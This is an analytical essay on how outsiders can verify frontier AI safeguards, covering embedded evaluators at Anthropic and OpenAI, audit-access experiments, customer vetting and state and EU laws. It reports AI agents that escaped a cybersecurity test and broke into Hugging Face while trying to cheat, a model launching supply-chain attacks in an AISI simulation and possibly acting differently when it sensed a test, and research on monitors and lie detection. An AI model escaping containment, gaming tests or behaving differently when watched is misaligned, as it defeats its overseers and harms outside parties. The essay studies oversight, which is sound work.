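This is a worrying result about the model, but it doesn't describe the product on sale, whose standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. OpenAI also monitors Astra's use of tools in the released service and can stop an agent that seems to be acting without authority. AISI also cautions that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, though AISI still thinks the model could attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

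In OpenAI's own tests, Astra seemed to behave better than Sol, the opposite of what AISI found. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and placed a honeypot nearby, a decoy system that a model could attack instead of doing the work. Sol tried to reach the decoy in 56% of tests and Astra never did. These tests also ran without active cyber safeguards, so the safeguards don't explain why the results differ. The most likely explanation is that the two situations were different. On 9 September OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings. AISI published its result later that month.

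Most of the published figures on Astra come from some version other than the one an ordinary customer gets:

| Result | What the testers ran | Does it describe the public version? |
|---|---|---|
| Very high scores for building exploits (OpenAI, September) | Astra "with Daybreak Blue access" | No, it shows what the model can do with safeguards relaxed |
| 91.5% of cyber jailbreak attempts refused, against 59% for Sol (OpenAI, September) | Apparently the model without its classifiers, as in the system card's jailbreak tests | Only in part, since the classifiers should stop some of the rest |
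| Supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs (AISI, September) | A pre-release version with the cyber classifiers off | No |
| Broke into the Zero Energy network in every completed run (AISI, December) | Astra with safeguards off | No |
| Refused every task on RemoteExploitBench (OpenAI, November) | Astra "with Daybreak Blue" | Probably, because Blue alone leaves the standard safeguards on |

The first and last rows have almost the same label but opposite results. In September, Astra with Blue access built exploits for recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In November, ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reported that Astra with Blue had refused every task on a different exploit test. Although the tests differ, the main reason is probably that the September scores describe access OpenAI was planning to offer through Blue but, by the end of November,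 still hadn't given to members without Red. A Blue member who relied on the September scores would have greatly overestimated what Astra would do for them.

A useful test report therefore needs to state the exact model, the access tier, the safeguards that were on, and the date, and to describe the target. Help Net Security notes that in the Zero Energy test, no security staff were watching the simulated network, AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections, and a router fault gave the models a better starting point than AISI intended. The result is still impressive, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time under the same conditions, but a well-staffed company would be harder to break into.

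Results don't carry over to the next version either. OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance worsen in both new models and adjusted their refusals in response, according to a passage from the GPT-6.2 system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz describes the problem as partly mitigated.

### Should the customer list be public?

AI makers have good security reasons to keep these customer lists private. Someone who wants a model with fewer restrictions could bribe or hack an approved customer, and a published list would make it easier to find one. Customers have commercial reasons too. A bank may not want it known that it is checking its own systems for security flaws, and a security firm may not want its rivals to know which tools it has.

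Early access to a strong model is valuable, and when the list of customers is secret, outsiders can't check whether the people granting access are being fair. A company that OpenAI turns down doesn't learn why, and can't find out whether a competitor with the same qualifications got in. In June OpenAI shared its partners' details with the government, but this was a weak check because the government was also approving the customers.

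TechCentral reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to that arrangement but not to extensive safety testing. He wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI added that making such a process permanent would keep advanced tools from developers, businesses, security professionals and partners abroad who could benefit from them. Officials replied, in effect, that early access lets them find threats before a model spreads widely.

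Altman has a point about political favouritism, which is a bigger danger when the government chooses customers in secret than when a company does. But he objects to who chooses, not to the secrecy. OpenAI itself picks the customers for Daybreak and doesn't explain its refusals. Some security researchers already complain that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

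Developers can disclose at least some of their vetted customers. OpenAI named Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and the security firm Calif as users of GPT-6 Cyber on the day the model launched, presumably with their agreement. Naming a customer also gives it a chance to answer accusations, as SK Telecom did when press accounts identified it as the Mythos customer that worried US officials. But a launch announcement that names a few well-known customers leaves out those who would rather not be named, and these are the customers an outsider would most want to check.

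A company could keep its customers' names private and still publish how many customers each tier has, their industries and countries, how many applications it rejects and how often it removes a customer. An independent auditor could read a random sample of the applications in confidence and report whether the company had followed its own rules. Together, these measures would let the public judge whether the company actually vets its customers, though they wouldn't satisfy a rejected applicant who wants to know about a particular rival.

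## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An auditor can read a company's vetting files only with the company's permission. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began hosting embedded evaluators. How much they conceded depends on what outsiders could already see a few months earlier.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the agents were trying to cheat on the test, and that the non-profits METR and Redwood Research documented the incident.

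*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the terms of the only outside investigation, which OpenAI allowed in August. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could look into seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. They could not send requests to the main model involved in the break-in.

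That last limit is probably the most serious. Records can show what the agents did, but an investigator has to rerun the model to find out how often it would do the same thing or whether a small change in the instructions would have stopped it.

OpenAI was stricter about publication in a second exercise that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information and the evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions, so readers couldn't tell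 whether the summary was complete.

METR, an outside evaluator, already had better access to unreleased models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating companies let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, but they still decided which private information it could disclose.

### What each company agreed to

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

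Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving it more access later.

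OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It will also assess OpenAI's monitoring.
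- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those at OpenAI, where most of the published detail concerns Apollo.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | A set task for each assessor; for Apollo, agreed claims about particular models and periods |
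| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty |
| Staff | Access modelled on an employee's, which Anthropic says includes speaking to staff directly | Apollo can talk to employees OpenAI has approved, and can suggest others |
| Internal messages | Not spelled out, though METR has roughly the system access of Anthropic's risk teams | No access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging tool, for any of the four |
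| Duration | No end date reported | Four months for Apollo |
| Who pays | METR, under the plan Anthropic described in September | METR takes no money from AI companies; unclear for the others |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings | Apollo will publish two reports; Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined, and METR can challenge it in public | OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |

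*OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (UA.News, relaying a TechCrunch report) adds that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data just because it might look bad.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's explanation quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo would need to find this in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it before publishing. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

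The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes. It also makes staff interviews much less useful for anything the company didn't write down.

### Did Altman keep his promise?

In September Sam Altman promised that evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI, matching a pledge from Anthropic. Several safety researchers say the November terms fall well short of this, according to the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

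Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected to the narrow scopes and the lack of access to Slack. She said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That rule would presumably discourage the employees with the most awkward things to report.

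Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, so he knows how such access works in practice. He was also one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, so he may have a grievance.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list and can get official statements about things they learn informally. All of this may be true, but the access still isn't like an employee's, because employees don't normally need permission to ask a colleague a question.

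OpenAI linked the scheme to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covered in the next section. Mowshowitz thinks the scheme plausibly meets those commitments, which ask for less than Altman did. He still welcomes the assessments, and that seems right. Four months with access to models in training is a big improvement on six days without access to the main model. Apollo can also tell readers what it wasn't able to assess, which the summer's monitoring reviewers couldn't fully do.

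METR's work at OpenAI is limited to the training run it is studying, but within that run it can set its own priorities, question intermediate versions of the model and decide what to test next. The Hugging Face investigators, with their seven questions, had much less freedom to follow up on unexpected findings.

### What the public gets to read

METR's first reports after the October announcement show how Anthropic's terms work in practice. One of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster.

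METR lists the important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they can't judge the missing evidence themselves, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers still have to trust someone, but now it is METR's reading of documents they can't see rather than Anthropic's word, which is an improvement if METR is more independent.

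METR disagreed with Anthropic in print. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the report, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. An outside reader couldn't have established this from public documents, and Anthropic didn't stop METR from publishing it.

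Anthropic might remove even more evidence from a report on public safeguards, because details of a classifier's weak points could help attackers as well as rival companies.

### Who pays, and who chooses

Anthropic's other embedded evaluator is the consulting company Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Anthropic funds the work directly but thinks pooled or government money should pay for such work in the long run. The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

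More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they want evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, whose payment doesn't depend on a favourable finding, and that have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Accenture appears not to meet the last requirement, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide.

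METR has a better claim to independence, since it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics still question that independence because of METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. At OpenAI, the doubts are mostly about Goodfire. Mowshowitz says its task closely resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down.

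The companies also choose their own evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also call for other ways of paying auditors, to make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

### Do the evaluators check the public versions?

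OpenAI's first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". These safeguards are largely the monitors that watch OpenAI's own agents. Different safeguards apply when a customer asks GPT-6 Astra for an exploit, and none of the evaluators in this first group is assigned to test them. OpenAI says it also works with third parties who mainly evaluate models that are deployed or close to release.

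The focus on training makes sense after the Hugging Face breach. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version before release couldn't have caught that incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company months before its release. Monitoring and company procedures also affect the risk, and testing the model alone would not cover them.

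METR's access at Anthropic is probably broad enough to examine the safeguards on Fable, but its November reports are about AI research. SecureBio's ongoing review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report is more relevant, but it assesses the company's written case rather than attacking the product to test its safeguards.

Of these evaluators, Accenture has the clearest assignment to check the safety restrictions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists "testing model safeguards" among Accenture's tasks, along with red-teaming. But Accenture also has the most business ties to Anthropic, its work is at an early stage, and its access and publication rights are more limited than METR's.

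As announced, then, neither scheme sets out to check whether the public gets the restricted version the company describes. Someone working inside could do this, and would need to inspect at least five things:

| What to inspect | What it would show | What might get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The live settings: system prompts, classifier cut-offs and routing rules | Whether customers get the version that the testers examined | Apollo's access covers only agreed claims and models |
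| Code that alters the model as it runs | Hidden limits on chosen subjects | Anthropic might treat some of it as model architecture, which is off limits |
| Every product and cloud service that uses the model | Whether the restrictions apply everywhere | The company could leave a service off the list |
| Reports of jailbreaks and the dates of repairs | How often the safeguards fail and for how long | The company would probably redact the details |
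| Exempt accounts and their applications | Whether the company follows its vetting rules | Anthropic keeps customer data from METR |

Inside access would make some hidden limits much easier to find. An outsider sending random requests to Fable 5 would have needed about 10,000 to be fairly sure of triggering the hidden limit even once. An evaluator with access to the service's code could have searched for the rule that switched the limit on.

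Inside access would also let the evaluator check a random sample of exempt accounts. If the company had properly vetted all 300 accounts in the sample, the evaluator could be 95% confident that it had wrongly approved fewer than 1% of exempt accounts, by the same formula as for 300 clean trials. This bound is more reliable than the one for jailbreaks, because application files don't change in response to the audit. The evaluator would need to choose the files from a complete list, and the company could redact the customers' names before handing them over.

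The work would also have to continue after the first inspection, since a company can change a cut-off in minutes. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodically examining slow-changing things such as management, reviewing major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring the service automatically in between.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or disprove specific safety claims. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI starts with four, including the claim that models haven't tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Evaluators could check a public version the same way, by testing a claim such as "No ordinary account can reach Astra without the cyber classifiers," which a single counterexample in the routing logs would disprove.

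### How much access does an audit need?

Companies often resist giving auditors access to a model's internal workings, so it matters whether auditors could manage with other kinds of access. Goyal and colleagues tested this in three simulated audits, varying the auditor's access, number of queries, and computing power.

In each simulation, the auditor is a small neural network called a probe. The researchers train it on examples with known answers, then measure how well it does on new ones. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's output. Higher levels add the scores or probabilities behind the output, then the activations in the model's hidden layers, starting with the last layer and working back towards the input. The researchers represent computing power by the number of parameters in the probe.

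| Audit | Models tested | Range of queries | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | More queries and computing power |
| Detect manipulation, where the developer reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access to internals, especially the early layers |
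| Detect lies in a language model's replies | 4 open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | The first step into the hidden layers, with modest help from queries and computing power |

(The classifiers here are small models that sort data into two classes, not safeguards.)

The first result is what statistics would lead you to expect. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages, and averages get more precise with more data. Take a model that answers yes about half the time. With 50 queries for each group, the standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of the error from chance, is:

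√(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points

With 200 queries for each group, it falls to 5 points. Seeing inside the model wouldn't remove the need for a reasonable sample.

Manipulation is different because the false response is one the model really gave, but to another input, so it can look normal by itself. The mismatch is easiest to spot in the early layers, presumably because they are closest to the input.

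More computing power helped the probe detect kinds of lies it hadn't been trained on, but more access didn't always help. One explanation is that a probe given a lot of internal data learns quirks of the lies in its training set.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors can sometimes trade one resource for another. If a company won't give an auditor deeper access to its model, the auditor could ask for many more queries instead. They plot curves of the resource combinations that give the same audit quality. These show how many extra queries would make up for losing a level of access, and where no number of queries would be enough.

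The fairness result probably applies fairly well to measuring safeguards' false alarms. Someone who wants to know how often Fable 5.1 blocks harmless biology questions needs a large, representative set of questions, and could do without the activations. The manipulation result is a good reason for an auditor to want access to internals when a company might show the auditor something different from what it gives customers. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier auditing game in which a team with a model's parameters and training data found its hidden objective, while a team with only API access didn't.

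The three audits are unlike the search for a jailbreak because no attacker adapts to a defence, and the task is to judge examples rather than invent one that works. The fairness and manipulation tests also used tiny models, and the fairness models learned from artificial data with five inputs each, whereas a commercial service is much more complex and has several layers of safeguards. The researchers didn't vary the kind of access that may help most with jailbreaks, which is the ability to switch a classifier off and see what it was catching.

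The probes also needed many examples whose true answers the researchers already knew. An auditor looking for manipulation at a real company would first have to get some confirmed cases of it. Better methods might do more with the same resources, so the results show the minimum an auditor could achieve.

### Where the schemes stand on the assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed four audit levels, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system and take much of what the company says on trust. At AAL-2, they examine the whole company and rely less on its word.

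Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1, which they called the peak of current practice, as a starting point for advanced AI generally. They wanted the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, and considered the top two levels infeasible for now. (The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, so three of OpenAI's four assessors have people who helped write the standard.)

Neither company has published an official grade for its scheme, so any placement is a judgement:

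- The Hugging Face inquiry was at most AAL-1. It dealt with a single incident, and the investigators couldn't even question the main model, which an AAL-1 auditor would expect to do.
- METR's work at Anthropic is close to AAL-2 in access. Its published findings deal with AI research, though, and AAL-2 calls for a view of the whole company.
- Apollo's and METR's assessments at OpenAI fall between the two levels. The access to models in training fits AAL-2, but the agreed scopes and, in Apollo's case, the approved list of staff leave more control with OpenAI.
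- Goodfire's work is hard to count as an audit at all, since its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers.

These grades apply only to the subjects the evaluators examine. METR could reach AAL-2 on AI research without providing any assurance about the claim that Fable blocks exploits. On public safeguards, the closest thing to an AAL-1 audit may still be the 2025 work by CAISI and the UK AISI on Anthropic's classifiers, in which they tried to break the protection customers would get.

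## What laws and agreements let outsiders check

METR and Apollo Research work inside Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies let them. A law could require companies to allow this. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI since 2024, and the US government has added two voluntary arrangements.

A hypothetical case shows the reach of each law and agreement. A developer writes in its system card that its public model blocks requests for help with altering viruses. Six months later, after complaints about refusals, an engineer raises the classifier's cut-off, and the model now answers about half of those requests. The model's parameters stay the same, and the company does not announce the change.

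| Instrument | Applies from | Who may check | What the public gets | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | The European Commission, or experts it appoints | Under the Code of Practice, summaries where they help to assess or reduce the risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Nobody has a right to inspect, but staff can report violations | The company's safety framework and a report on each new model | $1 million per violation |
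| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | A state office receives reports | The company's safety framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | An independent auditor hired by the company | A summary of the audit and a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 813 | Criteria due by January 2028 | A state-designated organisation, if the company hires one | The criteria for designation | None for developers |
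| California AB 1405 | January 2029 | A registered auditor, if the company hires one | A register of auditors | Removal of the auditor from the register |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | June 2026 | The US government, for up to 30 days before release | Little so far, since officials told CAISI to pause its public reports | None, because it is voluntary |
| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | An outside auditor | Whatever the company and its assessors publish | None, because it is voluntary |

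### The European Commission can inspect a model itself

The EU has the strongest power to inspect models. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents from the developer. If those aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can also ask the developer to add safeguards or withdraw the model, and can fine a developer that refuses.

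*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories have to give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework, which sets out how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Code also asks them to have independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks before release. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already accepted as safe, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, they must give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards.

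In the virus example, a signatory would have to tell the AI Office if the looser block undermined its earlier case that the model was safe. If the change is deliberate, the Code asks for the updated report before it reaches the market. But the company first judges whether the change is big enough to report, and an engineer adjusting a cut-off may not think of it as a regulatory matter. The AI Office could still find the change by comparing the live settings with the company's report. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

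### California requires disclosure and honesty

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties to check whether its safeguards work, but it doesn't have to promise that such checks will happen.

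The company must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A system card can serve as this report. The report must list generally applicable restrictions on use, and a large developer must add a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved.

The loosened virus block probably wouldn't require a new report. The law defines a frontier model by its training, and the engineer changed only a classifier that runs beside the model. The company's own framework also sets out how it decides when a modification is substantial. If the framework promised the block, loosening it would break the framework, which is itself a violation, unless the company changed the framework too. If that change were material, the company would have to publish it within 30 days, with its reasons.

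The ban on false statements could matter more. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The system card in the example was true when the company published it. If an executive who knew about the change repeated the claim afterwards, the company could be breaking the law. It is less clear whether leaving the old card online would count as making a false statement.

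"Catastrophic" also has a narrow meaning. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, and the model must contribute in one of a few listed ways. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is on the list, so the ban could cover a false claim about the virus block. Cyberattacks count only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A company that falsely claimed its public model wouldn't write exploits for human hackers might escape the ban.

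The law gives nobody a right to inspect the classifier, so the state would most likely find out through an employee. It protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The engineer who changed the cut-off might well be covered, but a contractor wouldn't be, because legislators removed contractors from the bill.

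Incident reporting wouldn't help until much later. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there's an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A weaker block isn't an incident on its own, since the definition mostly requires actual harm. Goyal and colleagues point out that even the Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger mandatory reporting. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the office doesn't have to review them. All these reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public gets only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

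Only the Attorney General can sue over these duties. The California Legislature capped the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that counts as a large developer. According to a California Legislature committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and would have required independent audits from 2030.

### The promises companies write for themselves

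SB 53 makes developers follow their own frameworks, so the state has little to enforce when a framework is vague. If the company in the example had promised only "appropriate safeguards" against biological misuse, it could loosen the block and still claim to be following its framework.

Vague promises are common. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall is avoidable.

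The researchers found that companies qualified their commitments with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a commitment has been kept. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards. Companies had also weakened some commitments without a clear explanation. SB 53's rule on publishing reasons should make such changes harder to make unnoticed.

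These totals cover far more than outside checks on safeguards, so they don't show how many companies promise such checks. The closest evidence is about internal oversight. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and Stelling and colleagues call independent oversight mechanisms "largely absent". A company that doesn't promise to let its own auditors examine its safety decisions seems unlikely to promise outsiders a regular look at its live classifiers.

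The study scores written commitments, and a company may do more than it has promised. It also describes older documents, since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and OpenAI was revising its own in August. It is also uncertain what a court would accept as a breach, and Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

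New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It doesn't require audits. In the virus example, outsiders would depend on what the company had promised and on someone inside speaking up, much as they would under California's law.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law closely tracks those of California and New York, and that its main addition is a compulsory independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from relying on documents that developers write about themselves to having someone else verify them.

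From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor every year. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the main requirements. The auditor must have demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. In the report, the auditor must assess the company's internal controls and whether the company has substantially complied with the law. The company must then publish a high-level summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and send both to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

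Of the state laws, only this one would require someone outside the company to check. Suppose the framework had promised the virus block and the engineer loosened it in February 2028. An auditor reviewing that year could compare the promise with the classifier's settings and the log of changes, and the public might read about the discrepancy in the redacted report. But by then the weaker block could have been in place for most of a year.

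"Substantial" compliance is also open to interpretation. An auditor might decide that a company with dozens of working safeguards substantially complied even though it had loosened one. If the block appeared only in the system card, the auditor might have no reason to examine it.

Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

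### Optional audits in California

California passed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. SB 813 has the state's Government Operations Agency write criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments, which is generous because developers don't have to use it.

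The full text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets some useful rules. A verification organisation can take money from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm caused by a model, the court can consider an audit done to a recognised standard but can't treat it as conclusive. An early draft, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Under that draft, the company in the virus example might have passed its assessment, loosened the block and still had an advantage in any lawsuit.

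From 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register before they audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or assign anyone to the audit who worked for the company on the same subject in the previous 12 months. They also can't have a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, which could be a problem for Accenture because it has a joint business group with Anthropic.

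Each audit report must describe what the auditor couldn't examine, including any gaps in access. Without that description, outsiders can't tell whether an audit with a clean result examined the classifiers at all. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it. If an auditor found that the company had loosened the virus block, the auditor would have to tell the company, but the law wouldn't require either of them to tell anyone else.

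### The voluntary arrangements

The executive order of 2 June 2026 gives the US government up to 30 days with a new model before release, if the developer agrees. Government testers could use that time to test how well the virus block works on the version they receive. They wouldn't see changes made after launch unless the company invited them back.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. OpenAI, quoted by ITPro, described the commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls". An auditor could reasonably ask to see the virus classifier. But OpenAI's first assessments under the Accord focus on models in training and internal use, and no court can make a signatory widen them. If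 an auditor found the loosened block and the company refused to fix it, the auditor could only resign or, if its contract allowed, publish the finding.

### Has anyone enforced a safeguard promise?

No developer appears to have paid a penalty under these laws for weakening a safeguard it had promised. Most of the laws are too new to have led to one. The EU's power to fine began in August 2026, and New York and Illinois won't start enforcing their laws until 2027.

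California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro reports that state Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. These allegations concern OpenAI's control over its own agents, so a customer who got a weaker block than the system card described would have a different complaint. The case could still help settle how far a company can be held to its public statements about safety.

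The regulators' cases against X over Grok are closer to being about a broken promise, but they had not led to a ruling by early December. The June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that a government can act quickly without an AI safety law, but an inspection under the EU's rules or an Illinois audit might have given the public an independent account of what was wrong.

Consumer protection law may be more useful for smaller failures. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers about what a product does, without having to show a risk of 50 deaths. It might have a case if a developer kept advertising a safety restriction after loosening it, but someone would still have to notice the change and prove that the company knew.

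## Does wide availability show that a model is safe?

People with no access to a company's classifiers, logs or staff can still see who is allowed to use its model, but this can mislead them if they treat it as a safety rating. They may assume that a model on sale to everyone must be safe and that one reserved for chosen partners must be dangerous. Google, for example, at first gave Gemini 4 Argon only to governments and trusted partners. Anyone who read only the headline of Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) would probably have concluded that the model was dangerous.

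"Safe" can mean that safeguards make a model hard to misuse, or that the model rarely does harm nobody asked for. A model can be safe in one sense but not the other.

### The best case for the inference

Some developers tie wide release to finished safeguards. Anthropic withheld Mythos-level abilities from the public until it judged its safeguards ready. In the month before it launched Fable 5, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them by moving staff from other teams. OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards before it releases a model rated High. If every developer followed such a rule and judged its own safeguards accurately, wide release would be good evidence that a model is safe.

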